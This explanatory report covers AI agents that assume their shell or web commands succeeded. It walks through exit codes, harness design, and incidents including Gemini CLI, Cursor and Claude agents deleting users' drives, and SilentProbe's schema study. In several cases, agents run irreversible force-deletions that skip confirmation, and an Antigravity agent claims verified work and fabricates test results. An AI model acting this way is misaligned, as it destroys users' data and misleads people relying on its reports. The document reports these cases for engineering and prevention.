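# Silent precondition failures when tool-using agents assume their commands succeeded

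## What an agent assumes when it runs a command

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action. These actions, usually called tool calls, may be shell commands, file edits or requests to web services. Nearly every tool call depends on something already being true. A command that saves a file needs an existing folder, permission to write there and enough disk space. A request to a web service needs a valid login and must stay within the service's rate limit, the cap on how many requests it accepts in a given time.

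When one of these preconditions is not met, the command fails. If the agent receives no sign of the failure, or overlooks it, it builds later steps on something that never happened. A sequence like this caused Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to lose a user's files in 2025. Shell scripts that continue after a failed line have caused the same trouble for decades. With an agent, however, the model writes each command as it goes, based on the text that the last one returned.

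### One pass through the loop

When an agent runs a command, the model only requests it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude emits a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Engineers call this other code, which is ordinary software, the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness around OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls.

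Anthropic's *Bash tool* traces an example shell command from request to result. A user asks for a list of the Python files in the current folder. The model returns a record that names the tool and the command, `ls *.py`. The developer's application runs the command in a shell that it keeps open and sends back the output, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`, with an identifier that ties it to the request. The model learns nothing about the disk beyond those two file names.

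A shell command can write its results to one stream, standard output, and error messages and warnings to another, standard error. When it ends, it returns an exit status, a number between 0 and 255. Under the convention described in GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash shell manual, zero means success and any other value means failure, so different values can identify different kinds of failure. For example, 127 means that the shell could not find the command, and 126 means that it found the command but could not execute it. GNU's *Exit status*, the corresponding page for the basic file and text utilities, lists fourteen programs that depart from this convention, including `test`, which returns 1 when a comparison is false.

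The harness developer decides how much of this reaches the model. OpenAI's *Shell* instructs developers to capture both streams and the outcome, and to preserve the output of commands with a non-zero exit so that the model can work out how to recover. Microsoft's documentation for the same interface shows the resulting record, with one field for each stream and one for the exit code. The sample code in *Bash tool* returns less. It merges the two streams into one text, prints a marker line after each command to find where the output stops, and returns whatever came before the marker. The same page tells developers to set an error flag on the result when a command fails, and gives "Permission denied" as an example, but the sample code neither collects the exit status nor sets the flag. If a developer uses the sample unchanged, a failed command is visible to the model only if it printed something.

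Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (*SWE-agent*, 2024) built SWE-agent, a research system for fixing software bugs, on top of the Linux shell. Whenever a command printed nothing, the harness inserted the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". The message was added for clarity, and it is true for most commands. But Yang and colleagues give empty output as the condition for inserting it, not a zero exit status, so a command that failed without printing anything would get the same message.

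### The report and the state

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call a tool atomic if the response the agent receives faithfully encodes how the call changed the state of the world, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. They call the path the response takes the response channel, and the path by which the action changes the world the effect channel. Agent frameworks commonly treat the two as one, and according to Mansoor and colleagues, so do the benchmarks ToolBench and AgentBench. In real services, the two are often separate. A network can drop the reply after the server has done the work. An operation with several parts can complete only some of them and still return a success code. A database can briefly show the old value after a write.

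Better reasoning does not always close this gap, and Wang (2026) gives a short argument why in *Callability Is Not Operability*. Let Γ(*h*) be what the tool's interface shows the agent after a history *h*. If Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) for two histories, and no next action is safe after both, then no agent that relies on Γ alone can guarantee a safe next action. Suppose a payment request times out. If the payment went through and only the reply was lost, a retry charges the customer twice. If the payment never happened, giving up leaves the bill unpaid. The agent sees the same timeout message in both cases. A stronger model may be better at guessing which history is likelier, but it cannot determine from the message which one occurred.

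The argument is sound, but it is weaker for a shell than for a payment server, because an agent using a shell can nearly always run another check. If it doubts that a folder exists, it can list the parent folder. The listing is another report rather than the state itself, but it usually settles the question. More often, the problem with shell commands is that nothing in the first report prompts the agent to check.

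### What it takes to create a folder

Suppose the job is to tidy some spreadsheets into a new folder. Two commands do it:

```
mkdir archive
mv *.csv archive/
```

A precondition is something that must be true before an action for it to have its intended effect, which is the change the action makes. For example, the effect of `mkdir archive` is that a folder named `archive` exists, which is a precondition for moving files into that folder with `mv`. In most plans with more than one step, the effect of one step is a precondition of a later one, so an agent that assumes the earlier step worked is also assuming that the later step's precondition holds.

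Creating an empty folder sounds as if it could hardly go wrong. The Linux man-pages project's *mkdir* (2025), the manual page for the kernel function that does the work, documents a good many ways. These are the ones that come up in ordinary use:

| What must be true beforehand | Error code if it is not |
|---|---|
| Every folder above the new one on the path exists | ENOENT |
| The name is legal and not too long | EINVAL, ENAMETOOLONG |
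| The process has permission to write in the parent folder | EACCES |
| The user has disk quota left, and the disk has room | EDQUOT, ENOSPC |
| Nothing else at that place already has the name | EEXIST |

The page lists sixteen distinct codes for this function and a close variant of it. The rest cover conditions such as a read-only disk, a shortage of kernel memory, a path with too many symbolic links (files that point to other files) and a filesystem that does not support folders. Two more codes, from an older Unix standard, appear only in a comment in the page's source text. The page ends with a note about "many infelicities" in NFS, a protocol for sharing disks over a network, some of which affect `mkdir`.

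Those are only the conditions that the kernel can detect. For the tidying job to come out as intended, the folder must also be in the right place, and no clean-up script may delete it a second later. One can keep adding to the list. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the qualification problem: the preconditions of a real action cannot all be listed in advance. (John McCarthy's classic illustration was everything that could stop a person from crossing a river in a rowing boat.)

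If a folder named `archive` already exists, `mkdir` fails with the code EEXIST, but the precondition of `mv` still holds and the spreadsheets will land where they should. If `archive` is an ordinary file, `mkdir` fails with the same code and the move cannot work. An agent therefore cannot conclude from an error alone that the state it wanted is absent, or from a clean report alone that it is present.

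### Three ways for the assumption to be wrong

A failure is loud if the agent receives an explicit error, and silent if the agent receives an apparently normal result or no message at all. An agent can make mistakes after either kind of failure, and three cases need to be distinguished because they need different fixes.

**An error came back and the agent ignored it.** The command is on the upper line and the text that returned is on the lower:

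```
mkdir /srv/archive
mkdir: cannot create directory '/srv/archive': Permission denied
```

The agent then issues the `mv` command anyway. This failure is loud, because everything the agent needed was in its prompt. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents go wrong when an error is visible to them. They ran four agents on multi-step tasks and used fault injection, deliberately breaking a tool in each of 2,100 runs. When the fault was a real permission error from the operating system, 15.3 percent of runs still ended in a fabrication, an answer that stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Some of those agents may have noticed the message and tried a workaround that failed.

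**The command failed and nothing reported it.** Here the person or model who wrote the command added an ending that throws error text away, a common habit for keeping logs tidy:

```
mkdir /srv/archive 2>/dev/null
(no output)
```

The exit status is still non-zero, so the agent can detect the failure if the harness passes that number on, but not if it returns only printed text. Whether the failure is silent therefore depends on both the command and the harness. Data reads can also fail silently. In one of the runs that Kaynar and colleagues describe, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table with no warning, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the true figure was 48,750. Faults that returned incomplete but normal-looking data led to fabrication in 38.3 percent of runs, two and a half times the rate for permission errors.

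**The command ran but did something other than intended.**

```
mkdir archive
(no output, exit status 0)
```

The folder can also exist but be in the wrong place. This can happen after a command hangs, because Anthropic recommends that the harness kill the shell after a deadline and start a new one, which does not keep the agent's working folder. The sample message reports that the command did not finish within 30 seconds but does not mention the lost working folder. An agent that ignores the timeout and continues will create `archive` wherever the new shell started.

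If an agent tries to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file whose lines have since shifted by one, it overwrites the wrong lines and gets a report of success. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, contrasts this with a command that uses an option the installed program does not support, which produces an error the agent can read and recover from. Althoubi uses "silent failure" only for actions that affect the wrong target with no signal; this report also uses it for commands that have no effect. In a test from *A Decade in a Day* (2026), an agent barred from using any command that inspects the state of its work turned a chair by 180 degrees and received a successful response, but the chair was still at right angles to the direction the task required.

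Checking the exit status would reveal the discarded error in the `/srv/archive` example, but not the misplaced folder or the overwritten lines. In those examples the program did exactly what the command specified, so finding the mistake would require looking at the folder or the file.

### Why success is the natural guess

On Unix-like systems, `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` print nothing when they work, so an agent that takes silence as success will nearly always be right. In a run that Yang and colleagues print in full, the model deletes a test script with `rm`. The reply doesn't mention the deletion and contains only a standing footer, which still lists the deleted script as the open file. The model reports that the removal succeeded and submits its work. The submitted patch contains only the intended bug fix, so the model's assumption was correct, and checking it would have added a round trip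 without changing the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 commands in 100 fail and that 95 in 100 failures print an error. If a command prints no error, the chance that it failed is 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.05), or about 0.1 percent. Few people would check at those odds. Over 200 commands, however, the chance of at least one failure without an error message is about 18 percent if failures are independent. They often are not, since a full disk, for example, breaks every later write as well. If a harness or a redirection discards all error text, the chance that a command with no visible error failed is the full 2 percent.

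There are four main views on where to fix silent precondition failures. The first is that tools should report their own failures in a form that no agent could mistake for a normal result. The second is that the model should learn to check what an action did before relying on it. The third is that the harness and other software around the model should do the checking, as in Althoubi's program, which inspects each command before it runs. The fourth is that agents should observe the actual state after they act and keep the means to undo what they did, because no list of preconditions is ever complete (the qualification problem).

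## How a failed command makes the next ones harmful

A command that fails and changes nothing is harmless by itself, but it can lead to damage when the agent goes on to run commands it would have written differently, or not at all, had it known the true state of the machine. The best-known example is the Gemini CLI case of July 2025. The user's files survived and `mkdir` may well have worked, although most published accounts say that a failed `mkdir` led to the files' destruction. The case still shows how one unchecked step leads to the next.

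### The Gemini CLI case

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the case to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes him as a product manager at the security firm Cyware, not a developer. He published an account titled *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the commands and argued over what the commands had done, in a discussion mirrored on frontpage.

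Gupta had opened the agent in a test folder on his desktop. He asked it to rename that folder and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and went on to the other half of the request with two commands:

```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots stand for the folder one level up, here the desktop, and the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. The agent assumed `mkdir` had worked and ran the move. When it next listed the test folder, the files were gone but the subfolders were still there, because `move *` moves only files. It then began moving the subfolders with more commands. A listing of the desktop showed nothing called "anuraag_xyz project". By the end the test folder was empty, and the agent told Gupta that its security constraints kept it from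 searching anywhere else.

The widely repeated explanation came from the model's closing apology, in which it wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and "I have lost your data". This is poor evidence of the cause, because the model wrote the apology from the text in its prompt, the same text that had misled it a few steps earlier, and had no other way to see the disk. According to Gupta's post, with no folder to move the files into, Windows had renamed each one in turn to "anuraag_xyz project", overwriting the one before, so that only the last survived. He acknowledged that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

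Several Hacker News readers doubted this account. One pointed out that if it were right, the last file should still have been on the desktop under its new name, and it was not. Another suggested that the files were in the root of the drive. The last comment in the frontpage thread quotes a later message from Gupta on GitHub, where he had reported the bug. He wrote that he had found the files in `C:\` and that the explanations from Gemini and Claude had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". Even so, the AI Incident Database still lists the case as a deletion, and OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) describes "irreversible data loss".

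### When a move turns into an overwrite

The mechanism in Gupta's post does exist, in a narrower form. The Windows `move` command does two jobs. As *MOVE (DOS command)* explains, `move foo bar` puts `foo` inside `bar` if `bar` is an existing folder, and otherwise renames `foo` to `bar`. Suppose an agent believes that it has created a folder called `archive` one level up, that no such folder exists, and that the agent moves three files there one at a time:

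| Command | Result the agent expects | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| `move notes.txt ..\archive` | `archive` holds the notes | The notes become a file named `archive` |
| `move budget.csv ..\archive` | `archive` holds two files | The budget replaces the notes |
| `move plan.docx ..\archive` | `archive` holds three files | The plan replaces the budget |

At the end, only one file is left, a Word document named `archive` with no extension. The notes and the budget are gone. Each command the agent typed was correct for the state it assumed.

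According to Microsoft's documentation, the Windows `move` command prompts for confirmation before overwriting an existing file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of commands that Windows runs in one go). The `/y` option turns the prompt off, and so can a setting called COPYCMD that someone may have made long before. The three-file loss therefore requires a missing folder, a separate command for each file, and a suppressed prompt. On Linux, the first two conditions are enough, because `mv` overwrites without prompting by default.

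The agent in Gupta's session used an asterisk, which is important because it lets `move` act on several files at once. Two readers reported that `move` with several files and no target folder stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". If so, Gupta's files never left the test folder. A third reader maintained that the command creates the missing folder. Nothing gets overwritten in either case. The post cited Microsoft's page to support its claim about renaming, but the page does not cover a missing target.

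The files probably ended up in `C:\` because of a quoting fault, although nobody has confirmed this. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript programs, and on Windows it passed its commands to the old command interpreter, cmd.exe. *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (Copilot, 2026), a repair to an unrelated program, describes how the two can treat quotation marks differently. Node.js puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a command to mark it as part of the text, but the backslash doesn't have that meaning in cmd.exe. The path in Gupta's session would have reached cmd.exe as `\"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`, and on Windows a path that begins with a backslash starts from the root of the drive. The root has no parent folder for the two dots to refer to, so the folder would be `C:\anuraag_xyz project`.

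On this reading, `mkdir` and every move succeeded, but in the wrong place. That would explain why no error message appeared, the test folder was emptied, the desktop had no new folder, and Gupta found his files where he did. A Hacker News reader had proposed something similar, that `mkdir` had worked but not in the location the agent expected. Either way, listing the desktop after `mkdir`, before moving any files, would have shown that the folder was not there.

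### The same command in a different state

An agent working through a task has a belief about the machine's state, *b*, which at the start matches the actual state, *s*. When a command fails silently, the agent updates *b* as though the command had worked, while *s* stays the same or changes in some other way. The agent then chooses its next command for what it would do in *b*, but the machine runs it in *s*. Because the effect of one step is usually the precondition of a later one, the mismatch tends to affect the task soon.

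After a command fails, the next one often stops with an error, which gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake. The dangerous commands are those that are valid whether or not the earlier command succeeded, but do different things in each case. For example, when a reader in the frontpage discussion tried to move three files into a missing folder on Linux, `mv` gave an error. When another reader tried it with one file, `mv` renamed the file and returned exit status 0. An agent that wrongly assumes the folder exists would therefore get an error when moving three files, but not when moving one.

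Ending the target with a backslash on Windows, or a slash on Linux, removes the ambiguity. The target can then only mean a folder, and the command fails if that folder is missing. One reader ran `move 1 ..\1\` and got the error "The system cannot find the path specified". The example in Microsoft's documentation includes the trailing backslash, but the agent in Gupta's session left it out.

### Deleting from the wrong place

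Many commands depend on the current folder, which the command itself does not mention. A typical pair clears out the results of an earlier build:

```
cd build
rm -rf *
```

The first line moves into the folder `build`, and the second deletes everything in the current folder without asking. If `build` does not exist, `cd` prints an error and the shell stays where it was, so the second line deletes the project instead. An agent that sends both lines in a single tool call sees the error only after the deletion. Joining the lines with `&&`, which runs the second command only if the first returned zero, prevents this accident.

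People have been writing this bug for as long as there have been shells. In January 2015 a user of Steam for Linux, the program through which Valve sells and runs games, reported that it had deleted everything he owned on the machine. Steam's start-up script worked out where it was installed by changing into its own folder and recording the result:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
```

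Further down, a routine for resetting the installation emptied that folder:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

If the `cd` in the first line fails, the shell does not run `echo`, and `STEAMROOT` is empty. The second line becomes `rm -rf "/"*`, which deletes every file the user has permission to delete. The Linux version of `rm` does not delete the root folder itself, but this safeguard did not help because the shell had already expanded the asterisk into a list of the folders inside the root. The user had moved his Steam folder to another drive shortly before. He also lost the backups on an external disk because it was connected at the time.

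Whoever wrote the deletion command put the comment "Scary!" above it and evidently knew it was dangerous, but the script never checked whether the variable was empty. No language model was involved. The only real difference with an agent is that Valve could fix the script once for all its users, whereas an agent may write the same two lines again on another machine.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a recent parallel with an agent and attributes the loss to a "fatal variable collision". A collision usually means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things, so one part reads a value the other has left there. As in the Steam script, the safety of a deletion that depends on a variable is determined by whatever last set that variable.

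Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported deletions on Windows that involve the quoting fault described above. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user typed "sync" to bring a code repository up to date. The agent hit a permission problem with a folder and tried to remove it, but cmd.exe misread the path as the root of the drive. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the agent was trying to delete one temporary folder left over from converting a spreadsheet. If quoting also caused the Gemini failure, the damage differed because the agents passed the garbled path to different commands. Gupta's agent used `mkdir` and `move`, so his files only ended up in the wrong place, while the Cursor agents used a delete command and erased much of what was on the users' disks. A reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q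 on Windows* adds that this form of deletion bypasses the Recycle Bin.

*Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* includes the exact command that forced the user to reinstall Windows. The agent had just moved some material and was trying to remove the source folder, a step it described as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". On Windows, plain `rmdir` removes a folder only if it is empty. The agent added `/s`, which also deletes the contents, and `/q`, which suppresses the request for confirmation. An empty folder would have needed neither option, and without them the command would have tested the agent's assumption that the folder was empty.

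In the same command line, the agent followed the deletion with a short Python program that checked whether the folder still existed. This postcondition check correctly tested for the intended effect, but it could not detect unintended ones. It would pass whether the command had deleted only the folder or the rest of the drive as well.

### Running a half-finished job again

An agent can also do harm by treating a command that succeeded as one that failed. Suppose an agent writes a script to send 500 invoices through a web service, and the service stops accepting requests after 250 because the account has reached its rate limit. The script ends with an error, so the agent waits a minute and runs it again from the top.

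The first 250 customers now have two invoices. If the limit is still 250, the second run stops at the same place as the first, so the other 250 customers have none. Each further attempt sends another copy to the first 250. The agent was right that the job had failed, but it wrongly assumed that a failed job changes nothing.

Whether a rerun does harm depends on the operation. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but sending the customer a letter is not. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique key to each request, and they ignore a request whose key they have already seen, so the caller can safely retry a charge with the same key. Without such a safeguard, the agent needs a record of which items went through. For example, a script can write a line to a file after each success and skip those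 items on the next run. A small risk of duplicates remains, because the script can crash after sending an invoice but before recording it.

The reverse error is harder to notice. If the script logs each refusal and carries on, it finishes the list and exits with status 0. The agent then reports that it sent 500 invoices, and nobody finds out that 250 are missing until the payments don't arrive.

### Removing a lock

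A lock is a marker that one program leaves to keep others from changing the same data at the same time. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, creates a file called `index.lock` while it updates its list of staged changes, then deletes the file. If the lock is already there, a second Git command stops with an error. According to the error message, another Git process may be running, or an earlier one may have crashed and left its lock behind, in which case the user should remove the file by hand.

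An agent that gets this message can simply remove the lock, and this is usually right, because crashed processes do leave stale locks. But if the user's editor is partway through an update, or a second agent is working in the same folder, removing the lock lets two programs write at once. One can replace the good file with the other's half-written one, or discard changes the other had just recorded. The agent's own command will probably still succeed, with exit status 0.

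The precondition is that no other program is writing, and the lock signals that one is. If an agent deletes the lock, a command that would have stopped with an error may instead fail silently. The agent could check the list of running processes instead, which normally shows whether the lock is still in use if everything runs on one computer. On a disk shared over a network, the process that holds the lock may be on a machine the agent cannot see, and the lock's age is then only a hint.

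### Cleaning up the only copy

Agents often finish a job by deleting what they take to be leftovers. Consider a move to a backup disk in two steps:

```
cp -r photos /mnt/backup/
rm -r photos
```

The deletion is harmless if the copy is complete, but the backup disk may have filled up partway through, with `cp` printing an error in the middle of a long output. The deletion then destroys the only complete set of photographs. The disk may also not be connected. On Linux, `/mnt/backup` is then still an ordinary empty folder on the main disk, and `cp` copies the photographs there without an error. They survive the deletion, but on the same disk as before, so the user has no backup but believes there is one.

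Cleanup is risky because the agent deletes one object based on a belief about another. It can safely delete the original photographs only if the copy is good, and it can't tell that by inspecting the original folder. Similarly, a temporary folder is safe to delete only if it really is the temporary one and nothing else depends on it.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it to undo an earlier error, and then apologised for a typo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. This fits the cleanup pattern, since the agent deleted an original believing it was a disposable copy. It fits the failed-command pattern less well, because the immediate cause was confusing one folder with another. A similar confusion arises with links, which look like folders but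 point to other folders, as in the case reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

Cleanup after an error deserves extra scrutiny. The agent did not expect the error, so its beliefs about the machine's state are at their least reliable, and cleanup usually means deleting something.

### How small chances add up

Let *p* be the chance that any one command fails silently. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance that a run of *n* commands contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5 percent and 100 commands, 0.995 to the power of 100 is about 0.61, so the chance of at least one silent failure is 39 percent. The rates in the table are illustrative and not measurements:

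| Chance of silent failure per command | 20 commands | 100 commands | 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 92 percent |
| 2 percent | 33 percent | 87 percent | over 99.9 percent |

A task of several hundred tool calls is therefore likely to run cleanly only if the silent failure rate per command, *p*, is very low. To keep the chance of any silent failure below 5 percent over 500 commands, *p* has to be about 0.01 percent.

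Most silent failures do no harm, because a later command must both rely on the missing effect and do damage without it. If one silent failure in ten leads to damage, the chance of damage in the 100-command example falls from 39 percent to about 5 percent. The risk also depends on how soon an error reveals the failure. If each later command has a one-in-ten chance of producing such an error, the agent will issue an average of nine commands on a false assumption before finding out. Those commands could do harm if they delete files, but not if they only list them.

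The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. A Cursor user reports in *[Windows] Agent Shell tool silently no-ops* that a `#` anywhere in the project folder's path disabled the agent's shell. Every command returned in about 40 milliseconds with exit status 0 and no output, but had no effect. The same thing happened in three different shells, while the editor's ordinary terminal ran the same commands correctly.

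Suppose one project folder in 200 has a fault like this and nothing else goes wrong. The average rate of silent failure per command is still 0.5 percent. But the chance that a run of 100 commands contains a silent failure is also 0.5 percent, instead of the 39 percent it would be if failures were scattered at random, and in an affected run all 100 commands fail. Checking the result of the first command would expose the `#` fault immediately, but with random failures, a good first result would give no assurance about the ninetieth command.

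## The view that tools should report their failures

As Wang's example of the timed-out payment showed, an agent cannot tell success from failure when the tool returns the same reply for both. On this view, whoever built the tool is at fault. In most cases some program did detect the failure, but the information was lost before it reached the agent. Fixing the tool would also help every agent that uses it, including weak models, whereas a model that checks its own work has to run the check on every call.

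In *SilentProbe* (2026), for example, Li, Guo and colleagues sent four searches to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer size. All four returned status 200, the web's code for success.

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | (no size given) | 160,884 |

The service uses the term `vp`, so the second search matched nobody. It also expects a comma in the size range. The third search used a hyphen, so the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search without one. An agent might doubt that companies of this size have no vice presidents, but the third result looks plausible.

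### Five preconditions and their error signals

Operating systems and web standards already have a signal for most missing preconditions. The table lists the proper signal for five of them and one way each signal gets lost.

| Precondition | Proper report when it is missing | How the report gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The directory exists | ENOENT, "No such file or directory", non-zero exit status | The command discards error text and the harness returns only printed text |
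| The process has permission | EACCES, "Permission denied"; on the web, status 403 | A web server answers 404 instead, as if the item did not exist |
| No other program holds the lock | From Git, an error about `index.lock`; on the web, 409 Conflict is the nearest general code | The first program drops its lock too early, so the second gets no error |
| The user has quota left | EDQUOT or ENOSPC | On a network disk, the error arrives late and the program ignores it |
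| The caller is under the rate limit | Status 429, sometimes with a waiting time | The service sends a bare 400, the general code for a bad request |

Most of the web codes come from the HTTP specification, which the RFC Editor publishes. The specification explicitly allows a server to answer 404 instead of 403 to hide that a forbidden item exists. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added 429, which a server can send with or without a waiting time.

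Even carefully written software can easily miss the quota error. According to the Linux manual's *close(2)*, a disk shared over NFS normally reports the error only on a write after the one that exceeds the quota, or when the program closes the file. Many programs never check whether closing a file succeeded, and the manual lists disk quotas and NFS as cases where this silently loses data. Even after a successful close, Linux may not have written the data to disk yet.

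Even when a tool reports an error, the error can be ambiguous. Arch Linux's *mkdir(2)* manual page lists ENOSPC for both a full disk and an exhausted quota. A user who has exhausted their quota can delete some of their own files and try again, but on a full disk the files taking up the space may belong to somebody else.

When a Linux program closes a file, it loses every record lock it holds on that file, even if it took the lock through another file descriptor. A program that has locked a file therefore loses the lock if it opens the file again, reads a line and closes it. It receives no message, and the next program to request the lock gets it.

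### How the shell loses an error

The shell behaves as documented in all the cases below. Problems arise because convenient ways of writing a command often change which program's result the shell returns.

```
mkdir /srv/archive; echo "setup finished"
mkdir /srv/archive && echo "setup finished"
```

GNU's *Lists of Commands* explains that when a semicolon separates two commands, the shell runs them in order and returns the exit status of the last one. Since `echo` almost always succeeds, the first line returns zero and prints "setup finished" whether or not the folder exists. The error from `mkdir` still appears in the output, one line above that message. With `&&`, if `mkdir` fails, the message isn't printed and the harness receives a non-zero status.

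```
python import_sales.py | tail -n 5
```

In this pipeline, the vertical bar feeds the output of the import script to `tail`, which prints the last five lines, a sensible way to keep a long log out of the agent's prompt. But according to GNU's *Pipelines*, the exit status of a pipeline is that of its last program, so if the import crashes halfway, `tail` still prints its five lines and the status is zero. The setting `pipefail` makes the whole pipeline return a non-zero status when any program in it fails. It is probably off by default because it can report a failure when nothing is wrong. For example, if the last program is `head`, which stops reading once it has enough lines, the program before it may end with an error.

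```
find / -name "budget.csv" 2>/dev/null
```

When people use `find` to search the whole disk for a file, they discard its error text because it includes an error for every folder `find` cannot open. An empty result can then mean either that the file does not exist or that it is in a folder the user cannot read. The exit status still differs between these cases, unless the command also ends in `|| true`, a common addition that makes the status zero after any failure.

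```
cp -r photos /mnt/backup/ &
```

The final `&` starts the copy in the background. The shell does not wait for it and immediately returns an exit status of zero. If the disk fills up a minute later and the copy fails, that zero is already in the agent's prompt. The agent can get the copy's real exit status later if it remembers to run `wait`.

```
head -n 100 orders.csv
```

A command that prints the first 100 lines of a file succeeds and gives the same output whether the file has exactly 100 lines or a million. Harnesses also shorten long output to save space in the prompt. If a harness cuts out the middle without leaving a note, it may remove the only line that reported an error.

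### How web services lose one

HTTP has a counterpart to the background job. A server may answer a request with status 202, Accepted, before doing any work. The specification calls this code "intentionally noncommittal" because the server may still refuse the request when its turn comes, and HTTP has no way to send a second status code afterwards. The reply ought to tell the client where to check on progress, but an agent that takes "accepted" to mean "done" will not check.

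A server can also answer 200 after ignoring part of a request. For example, the specification lets a server ignore a request for part of a file and send the whole file with status 200. The client can tell, because a partial reply carries a different code, 206. Ordinary search filters have no equivalent code, so the service in the example above returned 160,884 people with nothing to show that it had dropped the size limit.

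A server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, often sits between the web service and the agent. MCP results carry a flag for errors, but the server has to set it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists a fault in which the server returns a success response although the underlying tool has failed. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) provoked 21 failures on ten servers. In three of them, the server returned a success response and only the wording of the reply indicated the failure.

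In the other 18 cases, the flag or an error code marked the failure but did not identify its specific cause. The text gave the cause in 19 of the 21 cases. A language model can read that text, but ordinary software cannot rely on it. MCP also has no standard field for how long to wait or whether repeating the call is safe. Mehan judged all the cases alone and avoided provoking rate limits and timeouts, so we still don't know how well these servers report the failures after which repeating a call is most dangerous.

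### Files that never reached the disk

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a single user's report on Google's developer forum, describes what may be the same confusion between "accepted" and "done". The user had asked Antigravity, a Google program for writing code with an agent, for a new feature. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, displayed changes to seven files, two of them new. The user clicked "Accept all". The agent then announced that it had built and verified the feature, and included the output of tests that had passed.

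The user searched the disk and the project's version history and found neither of the new files. According to the post, none of the changes reached the disk, but the post also quotes a reply in which the agent mentions that the user had found part of one change.

When confronted with this, the agent wrote that its file-writing tool had returned "Created file" when it had only stored a proposal for the user to approve. If so, the tool's message was false when the agent read it, and an accurate one ("proposed, not yet written") would be easy to supply. But this explanation comes from the model, and the model's account of the Gemini CLI case turned out to be wrong. It also doesn't explain why the files were still missing after the user had approved them. According to the same account, the model made up the test results. A better message from the file-writing tool might have prevented that, but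 the tool was not responsible for the invention.

### SilentProbe

The people-search example shows that tools can mislead agents. In August 2026 Li and colleagues asked whether one can predict, before making a call, where this will happen. All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, a company that sells access to many vendors' web services through a single interface. They ran the study through Monid and disclose the connection in the paper.

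Their prediction depends on the schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's parameters. A schema can list a parameter's permitted values, specify a format or set numerical limits, and software can then reject bad values automatically. Vendors often put the rule in the written description instead, where only a reader can apply it. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public schema documents. Only 15.2 percent of the parameters had any constraint that software could check, and 7.5 percent had a list of permitted values. In 40.1 percent of the documents, at least one rule appeared only in prose.

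The 15.2 percent figure is not as bad as it sounds, because many of the remaining parameters presumably take free text, such as a name or a search phrase, and need no constraint. Rules that existed only in prose affected at most about 2.4 percent of the parameters, though the deliberately cautious search for them will have missed some.

To find out what happens when a caller breaks a rule, Li and colleagues compared three calls for each parameter: one without it, one with a valid value, and one with a slightly altered value. They compared the number of results and the identity of the first five. In the people search, these are the calls that matter:

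- No company size: 160,884 people.
- The valid size `51,200`: 28,417 people.
- The altered size `51-200`: 160,884 people.

The altered call returned the same results as the call without the parameter, so the service ignored the filter. If the results had matched those of the valid call, the service would have treated the variant as the valid value. If the altered call had returned nothing while the valid call returned results, the service would have searched for a term it does not use. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing replies from more than one call.

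The comparison works only if the valid filter changes the results. It did not for 42 of the 135 parameters, so Li and colleagues excluded them, along with 22 for which the service rejected the supposedly valid value. The service may always ignore some of these 42 filters, so the study is more likely to understate silent failure than to overstate it. Li and colleagues also repeated every call that returned an error, because one vendor signals its rate limit with a bare 400, which looks the same as a rejection of the value.

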